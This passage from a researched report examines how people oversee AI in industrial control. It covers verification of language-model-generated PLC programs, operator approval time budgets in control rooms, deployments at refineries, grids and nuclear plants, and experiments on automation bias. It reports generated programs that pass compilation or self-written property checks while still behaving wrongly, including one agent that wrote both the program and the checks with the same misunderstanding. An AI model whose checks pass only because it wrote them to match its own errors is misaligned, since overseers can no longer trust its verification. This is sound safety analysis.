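Their other test used two physical bench-top kits, each with a heater limited to 0.3 watts, far less than a phone charger delivers. A fan cooled one heater throughout, and the model had to keep the average temperature at a target. On the physical heaters, GPT-3.5's time-weighted error was about 35% larger than a conventional controller's. On a digital twin of the heaters, it was nearly three times the conventional controller's, mainly because that controller did much better there. Apart from these heaters and the air-drying plant in *Narrow and Deep*, every plant in the experiments covered so far was simulated.

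In the physical test, delays caused a problem that does not appear in a paused simulation. The model and its checks took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds. During that time, the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the temperatures moved away from the readings the model was using. This led to more rejections and longer delays. If validation is slow, conditions can change enough that an action that was right when checked is wrong by the time it arrives. A plant would presumably have to repeat at least the quick checks immediately before carrying out the action.

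Vyas and Mercangöz also found that the models were poor at predicting physics. In one example, a model's forecast of a heater's temperature was 3.3 K too high after 30 seconds. This is a good reason to leave prediction to a simulator, since a model reviewing its own proposal may repeat the mistake.

When retries run out, the 2026 framework hands over to a fallback, whereas the software in the heater test applied the best action found so far, even if it had not passed the checks. This does no harm at 0.3 watts, but on a reactor the same rule could let an action go ahead after failing every check.

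### From generated code to a running controller

A programmable logic controller runs its program in a loop. In each pass, called a scan, it reads the sensors, works through the program and updates its outputs. Engineers often write these programs in Structured Text, a language that looks somewhat like ordinary computer code. Language models can now produce Structured Text programs from a written description.

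Before downloading an AI-generated control program to a machine's controller, a site can compile it, verify it formally, test it in simulation and then on controller hardware, and have an engineer review it. These steps catch different errors.

Compiling translates the program into a form that the controller can run and finds misspelled names, broken statements and mismatched data types. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often programs that compile are still wrong. They gave 301 programming tasks to eight language models, using four methods of generation, and compared every output of each program with that of a reference program after every scan. Of 9,632 attempts, 84% compiled and 72% behaved correctly, so roughly one in seven programs that compiled was wrong. GPT-5.5 did better when simply asked for the program. In that case, 97% of its attempts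 compiled and 84% behaved correctly.

One of the errors involved a shift register, a row of four on/off values in which each scan moves every value one place along. When all four values are 1 and a 0 enters, the row should become 0111. GPT-4o's program updated the first value before copying it to the second, so the 0 spread through the whole row and gave 0000. Two scans later a reset cleared the row and the program's outputs matched the correct ones again, so a test that checked only the final state would have passed the program.

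Chen and colleagues found many such temporary errors. They tested 157 wrong programs, changing only how often the test checked the outputs. Checking only the last scan missed 98 of the programs, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. A machine could already have moved during the unchecked scans. Errors were also far more common in longer programs. When the reference program had at most 20 lines, 87% of directly generated programs behaved correctly, compared with 49% when it had more than 80.

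Formal verification tries to prove that a program meets a stated property in every state it can reach. For a gripper that lifts parts, an engineer might write

at every scan: lift → gripped

which means that whenever the lift command is on, the grip sensor must be on as well. A test covers only the input sequences that somebody thought to try. With 20 on/off inputs there are about a million combinations for a single scan and about a trillion for two in a row. Verification software uses logic to cover them together. It returns a proof, a counterexample that leads to the violation, or no conclusion.

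The verifier PLCverif, developed at the physics laboratory CERN, has been in production use since 2019, according to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026). *SemaPLC* (2026) presents a system for generating controller programs. Its evaluation compiles each program and then uses PLCverif to check properties derived from the requirements. It counts inconclusive results as failures, which is cautious but means that a low pass rate may partly reflect the limits of the verifier.

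Automatic checks also reject good programs. When Chen and colleagues ran a reconstruction of SemaPLC with GPT-4o, its built-in checks accepted 75 programs, 6 of which failed the scan-by-scan comparison, and rejected 42 that passed it. Such rejections waste engineers' time rather than damage machines, but a team that sees many of them may start to override the checks.

### What simulation adds

Compiling a program and comparing outputs do not involve the machine itself. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to simulated equipment. Each command changed the position of a device or workpiece, and the next sensor readings depended on the result. The 100 tasks cover moving equipment and handling materials. Each program was tested under several permitted conditions, such as a gripper that closes more slowly than usual, for a total of 473 cases.

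GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy tasks, 84% of the medium ones, where several functions belong to one job, and 25% of the hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. Some runs also broke a safety rule, for example by moving equipment when an interlock should have prevented it. On hard tasks, 65% of the motion runs and 32% of the handling runs broke a safety rule. Newer models may well do better, but every model that did reasonably well on the easier tasks did worse on hard tasks than on medium ones.

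Before the simulation, each program had to pass a basic check of its form and its input and output signals. Of the GPT-5.5 cases that passed, 37% then failed the task or broke a safety rule. The basic check did not include formal verification, so this figure does not measure how often formally verified programs fail.

Kim and colleagues also adapted four published systems that add their own verification and repair steps to GPT-5.5. None was consistently better than asking the model directly. One of them, AutoPLC, raised success on the hard handling tasks from 29% to 31% and reduced safety violations there from 34% to 25%, but it lowered success on the hard motion tasks from 23% to 13%.

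Engineers can next test the program on hardware by loading it into the same type of controller that the plant uses and feeding it simulated sensor signals on a bench. This can reveal a program that takes too long to finish a scan, a signal connected to the wrong address, or an instruction that one manufacturer's controller treats differently. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues ran their programs on a physical controller, so their pass rates don't account for such errors. *ESBMC-Arduino* addresses a related gap between the verified program and the version that runs on the device.

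Kim and colleagues say that physical use requires independent engineering review and validation for the specific equipment. That review is the last chance to notice that the program solves the wrong problem. Neither benchmark measured how many of the errors an engineer would have found by reading the code, which is a serious omission because a site would rely most on that step. After the review, the download should go through management of change, so that the site has a record of which version is running and can restore the old one.

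### Programs that meet an incomplete specification

A proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Kim and colleagues give the example of a program that tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. Suppose the wait is two seconds and the engineer specified two properties:

1. The lift never rises before the close command.
2. The lift never rises less than two seconds after the close command.

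The program satisfies both requirements in every reachable state, and a verifier will correctly prove it. But if the gripper takes three seconds to close on a cold morning, which may still be within its permitted range, the lift goes up before the gripper has a secure hold on the part. In the example the part stays behind, but a heavy part held at one edge could fall on somebody.

The missing property is the earlier one, lift → gripped. Adding it helps only if the sensor detects what the engineer thinks it detects. A switch that signals "jaws closed" also turns on when the jaws close on nothing, so the property holds at every scan even if the lift rises empty. To find this error, the verifier or simulator needs a description of the gripper and the part as well as the program.

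A specification can also be incomplete because it leaves out what the program must accomplish. A program that never moves anything satisfies every rule about what must never happen. GPT-4o came close to this on the easy motion tasks in PLCWorld, where its programs broke no safety rule but completed only 8% of the cases. It therefore makes sense to consider safety and task success together, as Kim and colleagues do.

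The hardest error to detect is a misunderstanding that appears in both the program and its specification. One of the adapted systems, Agents4PLC, generated both a program for handing over a workpiece and the properties to check it against. Both required the gripper to hold the workpiece until the receiver confirmed having it, but the simulated receiver could confirm only after the gripper had let go. The program passed all its property checks but waited forever in the simulation.

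Verification catches more misread requirements when the program and the properties it is checked against are written independently. As a rough illustration, suppose a programmer misreads a given requirement 5% of the time. If a different person writes the properties and independently misreads that requirement 5% of the time, both misread it in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If one model writes both from the same misreading, the figure can be as high as 5%, in which case verification has not reduced it. For people who trained together or work from the same ambiguous manual, the figure will be somewhere in between.

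Tests that a model writes for itself can still be useful. Chen and colleagues had a model write tests and then, in a separate session without access to those tests, write five versions of the program. Software repaired compilation errors with the model's help and picked the version that did best on the tests. The share of correct programs rose from 75% to 83%. They point out that the tests and the code can still contain the same misunderstanding, because separate sessions control only what information the model has.

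### Errors in the rules, simulators and specifications

People write the limits, procedures and plant models that all these checks rely on, sometimes with help from AI, and they make mistakes. Kim and colleagues revised 18 of the 100 task descriptions in PLCWorld after comments from four practitioners who reviewed them. Those tasks were small and invented, whereas a real plant's procedures are longer and include years of exceptions, so there is little reason to expect fewer problems in them. Chen and colleagues dropped 4 of 305 tasks after two engineers reviewed them. They still counted a program as correct if it agreed with the reference program, so a generated program that reproduced an error in the reference would pass.

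Simulators leave things out, often deliberately. PLCWorld's simulator does not model contact forces or bending, and Kim and colleagues have not compared its simulated equipment with measurements from real machines. The digital twin of Vyas and colleagues can test an action only against faults that somebody has already modelled. A plant's worst fault may be one that nobody expected, in which case the twin would simulate the wrong fault or none at all.

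Xia (2026) came to a similar view after several prototypes. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, he writes that the main limitations of his approach include its dependence on precise digital models and the continued need for people to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

Misra and colleagues warn that missing procedures, wrong limits or an unsuitable simulation can make ADMITBench's verdicts misleading. They wrote both plant profiles themselves, so nobody yet knows how well the method works with another team's profile. They propose a test on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a whole chemical plant. If a profile for that process required changes to the common software, they would count that as evidence against their claim that the method carries over to other plants.

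The checks may also have the same errors as the AI system. In the framework of Vyas and colleagues, the language model retrieves its knowledge of the plant from the same store of engineering data that supports the simulation. If a maintenance crew fits a smaller cooling pump and nobody updates that data, the model could propose a production rate that suits the old pump, and the proposal could pass the simulation because both use the outdated data. An independent interlock on the reactor's temperature would still work, because it depends on a measurement and not on the pump's data sheet. Until the interlock trips, the error may go unnoticed unless the operator who receives the proposal knows about the new pump.

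## Operator approval in control rooms

An operator who knows that a crew fitted a smaller pump can reject a proposal that passed simulation. To do so, the operator needs time to think, something to compare the proposal with, and permission to reject it. Time is often the scarcest of these in a control room.

### One approval, from alert to log entry

This example is hypothetical and uses round numbers. A drum in a refinery separates gas from liquid. Liquid normally enters and leaves at 100 cubic metres an hour, but the outlet valve begins to stick and lets through only 90, so the level rises by 2 percentage points a minute. An AI assistant in supervised mode monitors the unit. If nobody acts, the following happens.

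| Minute | Level | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | The outlet valve begins to stick |
| 1 | 62% | The software has enough readings to treat the rise as abnormal |
| 1.5 | 63% | The recommendation appears on the operator's screen |
| 6 | 72% | Last moment at which an approval still helps |
| 7.5 | 75% | The ordinary alarm sounds |
| 10 | 80% | An interlock shuts down the unit to keep liquid out of the gas compressor |

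The alert comes with a recommendation to cut the feed to 88 cubic metres an hour. The supporting evidence is the level trend, the two flow readings and a forecast that the level will reach 80% in 8.5 minutes. A good display would also show the main alternative explanation, a faulty level gauge. If the drum is actually running low, cutting the feed could empty it and let gas into the liquid line.

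The operator therefore checks a second gauge, preferably one that works on a different principle and that the assistant doesn't use. They also radio a colleague outside and ask them to read the sight glass, a window on the drum that shows the liquid directly.

If both agree with the assistant, the operator can accept the cut. The operator can also change it, for instance to 95 cubic metres an hour, or reject it because the second gauge shows a steady 60%. If the readings conflict, or the cut would disturb another unit, the shift supervisor decides.

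After the operator approves, the software repeats its quick checks because the level has risen since the assistant made its proposal. It then sends the new setpoint to the feed controller. In advisory mode, the operator types in the value, which takes a few seconds longer and could introduce an error.

The operator then checks that the feed meter shows 88 and that the level stops rising within about four minutes. If the feed has fallen but the level keeps rising, the diagnosis was probably wrong. If the feed hasn't fallen, the command didn't take effect.

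The last step is to log the approval. CISA recommends logging the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the AI a log identity separate from those of users and other machines. An approval also needs a note of what the person checked, such as "approved after sight glass read 70%", which shows an investigator that somebody looked at the drum. An entry that gives only the time, such as "Approved 14:05", is nearly useless to an investigator.

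### The time budget

The operator's share of the ten minutes is what remains after everything else has taken its part:

time to decide = time until the limit − detection − computation − equipment and process response

In the drum case this gives 10 − 1 − 0.5 − 4 = 4.5 minutes. The four-minute response time covers the feed valve's movement and the delay before the level reacts.

When the recommendation appears, the forecast shutdown is 8.5 minutes away. An operator who treats that as the deadline for approval could approve the cut at minute 8 and still lose the unit. It would be better for the screen to count down to the last moment when approval could still prevent the shutdown.

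Suppose the operator needs one minute to read the recommendation, 20 seconds to check the second gauge and three minutes to get a colleague's report from outside. That adds up to 4 minutes 20 seconds, which leaves ten seconds to spare. If the colleague is at the far end of the site, the report takes longer and the checks don't fit in the time available.

A small, reversible action can give the operator more time to decide. If the operator cuts the feed to 95 at minute 2, the rise slows to 1 point a minute once the cut takes effect at minute 6. The level then reaches 80% at minute 14 instead of minute 10, and the last moment to approve the full cut moves from minute 6 to minute 10. If the gauge turns out to be faulty, the small cut will have lost a little production and brought the drum slightly closer to emptying.

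The operator's time to decide is also sensitive to the forecast. If the level rises by 2.5 points a minute, it reaches the limit in 8 minutes instead of 10, and the operator has 2.5 minutes to decide instead of 4.5. A 20% error in the forecast time to the limit therefore cuts the operator's decision time by 44%.

A site could also give the operator more time without AI by lowering the ordinary alarm threshold. The alarm at 75% leaves 2.5 minutes before the shutdown, too few for a cut that needs four minutes. Setting it at 66%, which the level reaches at minute 3, would give the operator three minutes to decide, but harmless swings in the level would set it off more often. A forecast is worth having if it gives earlier warning with fewer false alarms than a lower threshold does, which a site can test on its own records.

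Sometimes there is too little time for a person to approve a recommendation. If a process will reach its limit in 20 seconds and the computation takes 30, the recommendation arrives too late. At the other extreme, a 30-day warning of a generator failure leaves two weeks for review if obtaining and fitting a part takes 16 days. Urgent and slow recommendations shouldn't share a screen, because an operator dealing with a filling drum has no use for a bearing order, and the planner who can use it works in another office.

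### Slow recommendations and management of change

CISA uses a predictive-maintenance system to illustrate how a site can monitor AI that only recommends. The system reads the plant's data but can't write to any equipment, and it recommends when to take machines out of service. Its recommendations would go through the site's existing management of change, whose steps CISA doesn't list. Suppose the system recommends stopping a cooling pump for 12 hours, and the replacement bearing is of a different type from the old one. The review might then run like this:

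1. Software compares the predicted downtime with earlier predictions. If pump jobs normally take 8 to 16 hours and the system predicts 200, the recommendation goes back to the people who maintain the model.
2. A maintenance engineer checks the recommendation against vibration readings and the pump's repair history, then writes a change request.
3. Process, maintenance and safety staff look for side effects, such as whether the standby pump can carry the load for 12 hours.
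4. A named manager approves the change, rejects it or attaches conditions.
5. The crew isolates the pump and fits the bearing. The site updates its drawings, parts list and digital twin.
6. Somebody confirms before the restart that the work matches the approval. The engineer later compares the pump's vibration with the forecast and closes the record.

The outlier test in step 1 comes from CISA's example, and the rest is a simplified version of a typical review. To replace a bearing with an identical one, many sites would skip most of the review and issue an ordinary work order, because nothing about the equipment changes.

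The same distinction limits what an operator may approve. In the simulated reactor, an operator can approve a setpoint of 338 K during a shift because it is within the accepted range. Raising the top of that range from 340 to 345 K changes the operating envelope, so it should go through management of change even if it looks sensible during a night shift. Otherwise a series of reasonable approvals could move the limit a long way without anyone having reviewed the total change.

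Sites should also review each new version of the AI model, since it may give different advice from the same readings. CISA wants sites to test AI systems as they would any new OT system, and wants vendors to tell customers if they find signs that a product can give improper advice.

Read-only access is a strong protection against wrong commands, because the software can affect a pump only if a person acts on its recommendation. It doesn't help if a planner copies every recommendation into a work order without checking it.

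### Honeywell's assistant

The best-known recent product of this kind is the Experion Operations Assistant, which the automation company Honeywell built on its plant control system. Honeywell (2024) announced a collaboration with the oil company Chevron on AI to assist refinery operators. The French company TotalEnergies then tried the assistant at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil residue to break it down into lighter products and solid coke. Honeywell (2026) launched the product commercially in March.

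According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), the assistant captures site-specific knowledge and uses language models to analyse data in real time. This is a limited commercial exception to CISA's placement of language models in business networks. The assistant is advisory. It warns operators of a coming problem, and they take the corrective action. The announcements don't state which actions operators may take alone and which need a supervisor, so presumably each refinery's existing rules apply.

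Honeywell's figures for the warning time vary. Honeywell (2025) reported preliminary results from Port Arthur, where the assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. In April 2026, Automation World reported an average of 5 to 10 minutes for the pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. The lower figure may reflect a second site or more data. Neither figure comes from an independent test.

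These minutes are counted from the warning to the alarm, not to when the interlock acts. In the drum case, the alarm comes 2.5 minutes before the shutdown and the feed cut needs four minutes. A warning 5 minutes before the alarm would therefore leave 5 + 2.5 − 4 = 3.5 minutes to decide, and a warning 10 minutes before would leave 8.5. The extra time could allow the operator to check the sight glass. However, some warnings may be much shorter than the average. Five warnings of 2, 4, 10, 20 and 24 minutes also average 12, but the operator would have very little time to check the first two.

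The 2025 announcement doesn't explain how the company measured the warning time. If an operator acts on a forecast and prevents the event, the alarm never sounds, so somebody has to estimate when it would have. The announcement also doesn't give the number of false warnings or missed events.

False warnings could matter more than the time operators spend checking. CISA advises sites to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. Suppose a unit has two real events in 30 days, and the assistant warns of both but also gives one false warning a day. Then 2 of its 32 warnings are right, about 6%. An operator who ignores every warning is right about 94% of the time but misses both events.

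### Electricity grids

Grid operators have published more about who makes the decisions. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, uses AI Genie, a language-model tool from the software company OATI, to help review planned outages. Power companies must request permission to take a line or generator out of service for maintenance, and a wrong entry can mislead the people who balance the grid that day. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes the plan for the tool, which looks for anomalies in new requests, identifies the parts of the grid they affect, and recommends next steps based on written procedures and similar past events.

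Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who both work for CAISO, write that operators make the final decision and the AI's suggestions are advisory. Introducing a new AI capability requires testing, review and approval by executives. An operator may therefore decide on an outage request with the tool's help, but may not decide to give the tool a new function.

*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account for OATI of a 2026 conference panel, reports that the tool is now in live use. As reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, CAISO receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 new transmission requests a day. Reviewing each day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time. Each night, before the reviewers start work, the tool analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. It shows the reviewers the evidence for each recommendation.

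If the 40 hours cover those 700 requests, a person spends about three and a half minutes on each, while the tool takes about one second. This comparison overstates the tool's advantage, since requests pass through several stages of review, some of them months ahead. The timing suits human approval well, because nobody has to decide within minutes and a reviewer who doubts a flag can ask the power company about it.

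Problems that the model misses are harder to handle. Someone in the panel's audience asked how to test for critical events that a model overlooks, and Khuhro reports that the answer included keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. Reviewers can catch these events only if they also read requests the model hasn't flagged. Checking a random sample of those requests would at least measure how often they contain errors. If 1% do and reviewers check 25 a night, they will find an error about every four nights, which is enough to estimate the rate within a few months.

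ERCOT, the operator that manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, is more tentative about language models. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning: forecasting battery charge and large flexible loads, and finding anomalies in market prices. ERCOT also sees potential for real-time recommendations to control room staff. It writes that language models' probabilistic nature and limited context restrict their reliability in critical applications, and that they are not adapted to physical principles, but it considers them promising as support under expert oversight. In Great Britain, NESO's *The Volta programme* describes innovation projects to bring AI into the national control room, including one with Alphabet's Tapestry.

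### Nuclear plants

Public documents on nuclear power describe AI mostly in engineering and maintenance rather than reactor control. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds regular public meetings on AI, and the agendas in its *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* give a fair picture of current work. In September 2025, researchers from two national laboratories and the NRC presented a tabletop study of machine learning for condition monitoring, which tracks the health of equipment from its readings. They had a draft report to discuss at the March 2026 meeting, which also included talks on AI-assisted engineering at the power company Constellation and on the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). One talk in 2025 concerned autonomous operation of advanced reactors, so interest extends to control as well.

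NIVA grew out of a document-search tool at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, agreed to the project in November 2024, and the tool had to manage more than two billion pages of old technical documents. Each diagnostic suggestion is meant to carry a citation, so engineers can compare it with the original plant records before anyone touches equipment.

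Here the engineer checks the AI's output against a document. This protects well against an invented figure, because the engineer can open the cited page and see whether the number is there. It is weaker against an outdated record, such as the data sheet of the replaced pump, because somebody has to go and look at the installed pump to find the error.

In nuclear plants, AI usually flags, prioritizes and summarizes, while qualified engineers, inspectors and operators make the final decision, according to *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* in Public Utilities Fortnightly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded in 2024 that its existing framework is generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. A plant that adds an AI assistant therefore probably keeps its existing chain of approval, in which a suggestion from software does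 not count as approval.

### What makes an approval real

Almost every company and grid operator in this field promises that people keep "final authority". The promise is easy to make, and it can be formally met in a control room where nobody has refused a recommendation all year.

An operator's authority to refuse a recommendation depends on what happens afterwards. An operator who rejects a feed cut will have to explain the decision to managers if the unit shuts down, but one who accepts a bad recommendation can put some of the blame on the assistant. Accepting is therefore safer for the operator, even when it isn't safer for the plant. A site can reduce this pressure by letting operators refuse without a supervisor's consent and by reviewing wrong acceptances as seriously as wrong refusals. It can also check the log for signs of automatic approval. If about 5% of recommendations are wrong,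 200 of them should include about ten bad ones, so a log showing that all 200 were accepted suggests that operators are approving them without checking.

Staffing decides whether the time budget is real. The checks on the drum take 4 minutes 20 seconds of the 4.5 available, which assumes that the operator has nothing else to do. If similar recommendations arrive at random, three an hour on average, the chance that another one arrives during the checks is

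1 − e^(−3 × 4.33/60) ≈ 0.19

or nearly one in five. During an upset the chance is higher, because one fault disturbs several units at once. The second recommendation then gets a glance, unless another qualified person is in the room. The person outside counts as well. A site that cuts its field crew because the AI monitors the equipment also loses the person who reads the sight glass.

A model's explanation of its output does not independently verify that output. ERCOT describes methods that show how much each input contributed to a prediction, or how the output would change if an input changed. These methods can show that the assistant relied heavily on one level gauge, but not that the gauge is wrong. CISA calls it an open question whether such tools are adequate for operational technology.

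Independent evidence is harder to get when fewer people work on site. In POWER, Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy describes Yggdrasil, an oil and gas project off Norway that Aker BP plans to start in 2027 and run from a control room in Stavanger. Two of its three platforms will normally have no crew. Koch, whose company supplies the control systems, also insists that operators must be able to verify every decision. On an empty platform, that would require cameras, inspection robots or separate sensors, because nobody could get there by helicopter within 4.5 minutes. If the same AI system interprets the camera images, they don't give the operator an independent check.

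The site also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. In the drum case, the feed stays unchanged and the interlock shuts down the unit at minute 10, which is safe but expensive. A better arrangement might alert the shift supervisor after two minutes and withdraw the recommendation at minute 6, so that a late click can't send an outdated command. Where doing nothing is unsafe, as with the vent under rising pressure, a relief valve or an interlock must be able to act without approval.

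Some designers may prefer to let the assistant carry out its recommendation if the operator does not respond in time. The system is then in closed-loop mode, with a chance for the operator to object. That may be acceptable for a small feed cut within set limits, but the site should assess it as closed-loop control, because operators are most likely to miss the deadline when they are already busy with another emergency.

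## How often people catch a wrong recommendation

An operator can have enough time, a second gauge and full permission to refuse, and still approve a bad recommendation. The share of wrong outputs that a check catches, d, depends on how often this happens. Companies don't appear to publish this figure for working control rooms, so estimates have to come from experiments. But most experiments in simulated control rooms have measured how well people work with correct advice.

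### An experiment at a simulated formaldehyde plant

Researchers in Turin, Dublin and elsewhere had volunteers operate a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It had 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant. Each session lasted two hours, according to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. The first hour was training, and in the second the participants faced three faults:

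1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator switches to a backup that starts slowly, and reduces the pump's power so that the tank pressure doesn't fall too far in the meantime.
3. A temperature control fails in a way that nobody can repair from the control room. The operator calls a supervisor, who sends somebody out, and has to keep the reactor from overheating until minute 18 while alarms pour in.

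Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared four arrangements of the control room, with 23 of the 92 participants in each.

| Group | Alarms sorted by priority | Procedures | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | Paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

The AI recommended actions but did not carry them out. A probabilistic model, built mainly from the plant's physical equations, identified the fault, forecast the next ten minutes and chose the best actions. A learned model then narrowed a recommended range to one value. For the first fault, the recommended range for nitrogen flow was 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the learned model suggested 5.6. If its value had fallen outside the range, the screen would have shown only the range.

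*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports on 48 participants, 23 without the AI and 25 with it. These were apparently groups 3 and 4 of the larger experiment, so the papers are not independent evidence. The table gives the average time from the start of the fault to the participant's first control action.

| Fault | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
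| Tank pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Temperature control, with many alarms | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. Amazu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared groups 3 and 4. With the AI, participants recovered faster from the first two faults and set off fewer alarms. During the third fault, the only significant change was that they acknowledged more alarms. The error rate, which counted participants who failed to keep the plant in a safe state, did not differ significantly between the groups for any fault.

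Sorting alarms by priority, a simpler measure, may have reduced errors more during the third fault. Group 2, which had the sorted alarms, had a significantly lower error rate than group 1 (p = 0.034, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). This is modest evidence, because the researchers made about 30 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would probably reach that level by chance.

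### Faster responses, lower awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. They asked participants questions at three points during each fault, scored the answers from 1 to 5, and had participants rate their own awareness afterwards. Participants with the AI scored significantly lower on the questions, but the two groups' self-ratings did not differ significantly.

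Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through a written procedure take longer but understand the situation better. Eye-tracking data in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) fit this explanation, since participants with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. If the AI then fails, a person who acted quickly on its advice may know less about the plant than one who worked through the procedure.

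This trade-off is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the scores suggest, because the questions were worded differently for the two groups. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) includes the questions. Participants without the AI had to name the alarm that needed checking first and explain why, while participants with the AI were asked what its message was about. This difference may explain part of the gap in scores. Abbas and colleagues also found that participants who acknowledged the AI's suggestions more often had higher awareness scores, as we would expect if the questions were about those suggestions.

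The evidence on workload is also mixed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload, but the overall score on their workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Of its six parts, only the frustration score was significantly lower with the AI. Heart rates were also lower, but this result was borderline.

The researchers advise using such a system mainly when time pressure rules out the normal procedures, and otherwise encouraging operators to work through the procedures themselves. Some participants did this unprompted and turned to the AI only when they were running out of time.

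Abbas and colleagues did not include any deliberately wrong AI advice in their experiment. They treated the AI's suggestions as "ideally optimal" and measured human error as the distance from them. For the second and third faults, the AI's first suggestion did not solve the problem, but the system detected this and replaced the suggestion automatically. A participant who accepted everything without thinking would therefore have done well. The experiment provides good evidence that correct advice speeds up the response to simple faults, but almost none about whether operators would catch a bad recommendation.

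### Experiments with wrong advice

To measure how often people catch errors, researchers have to give them wrong advice and count how often they accept it. The recent experiments that do this come from outside industry.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which the AI's advice was wrong in 25% of trials. Participants rejected wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and correct advice in 20.8%, for a total of 30.5%. They therefore caught about 39% of the errors (9.7 / 25) and accepted the other 61%. They also rejected about 28% of the correct advice (20.8 / 75).

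These participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. The AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials, but participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and so followed it in only 54.2%. They rejected wrong advice in 9.7% of trials, and even if they then chose the right answer every time, they were right in only about 64% of trials overall. This is an example of the problem raised earlier, in which a reviewer spoils more good outputs than they catch bad ones.

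In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants recruited online used an AI's help to make decisions about tutoring. The table puts the results for participants who saw only the AI's answer, without an explanation, next to the results for two of the displays from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

| Experiment | Condition | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | One display | 56% accepted its advice |
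| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Another display | 65% accepted its advice |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Tutors | 66% also wrong |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Lay participants | 76% also wrong |

The two measures differ slightly because a tutor may get a hard question wrong without any influence from the AI. *AI Knows Best?* accounts for this with a control group that had no AI suggestions. That group was wrong significantly less often on the same kind of question, so the wrong suggestions caused some of the errors, but not all.

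*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a stricter measure. The researchers record a person's decision before the advice appears, and count acceptance only when the two disagree. This separates people whom the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake anyway. In a plant, the check has failed in both cases, but the remedies differ. A better display might help an operator who was misled, while one who would have made the mistake anyway needs training or another source of information.

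Industrial research has studied related questions but has not established how often people catch a wrong recommendation. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a graphical dashboard with a language-model assistant in industrial tasks. It measures intended reliance, which is how willing participants said they were to rely on the system for later decisions. Their behavior may differ, since a person who intends to check everything may still click "approve" without checking at the end of a long shift.

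Researchers can test how often professionals catch a wrong recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which 35 physicians and other advanced practitioners worked through time-critical medical cases, with a quarter of the AI's recommendations deliberately wrong. The researchers warned them that the system could make mistakes but didn't say how often. A refinery could run the same test with its own operators on its training simulator.

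### How closely students resemble working crews

The formaldehyde participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25 and an hour's training on the plant. A working operator may have spent years with the same equipment, and would probably know, for example, that a certain gauge sticks in cold weather and have a colleague outside to ask. Experience helped slightly in *AI Knows Best?*, where tutors followed wrong suggestions less often than lay participants in most conditions. But when the AI was wrong, tutors who saw only its answer were also wrong about two-thirds of the time.

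Other differences could make students look better than a working crew. The students knew that something would go wrong within minutes, and each fault began 60 seconds into the run. A working operator may have seen only good advice for months, and a two-hour session can't show how that affects their checking.

The students' behaviour also shows that clicks don't reliably record whether someone checked the AI's suggestion. In *Lessons Learnt*, Amazu and colleagues note that participants often forgot to click the button that acknowledged the suggestion, and several did not notice the suggestion immediately. When two buttons had the same colour, one participant pressed "emergency shutdown" while trying to close a window. Working crews know their screens better, but their approval logs could contain some of the same errors.

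A plant can't take its value of d from an experiment in another field where 25% of the advice was wrong, but the results make a figure such as 90% look optimistic until the site has tested it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It may arise partly because people see the output before they form their own judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* discusses RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its estimate, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time. The paper suggests that the estimate acts as an anchor because staff never have to state their own judgement. Many control-room approval screens probably work the same way. People who drive among driverless mine trucks may also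 come to trust them too much.

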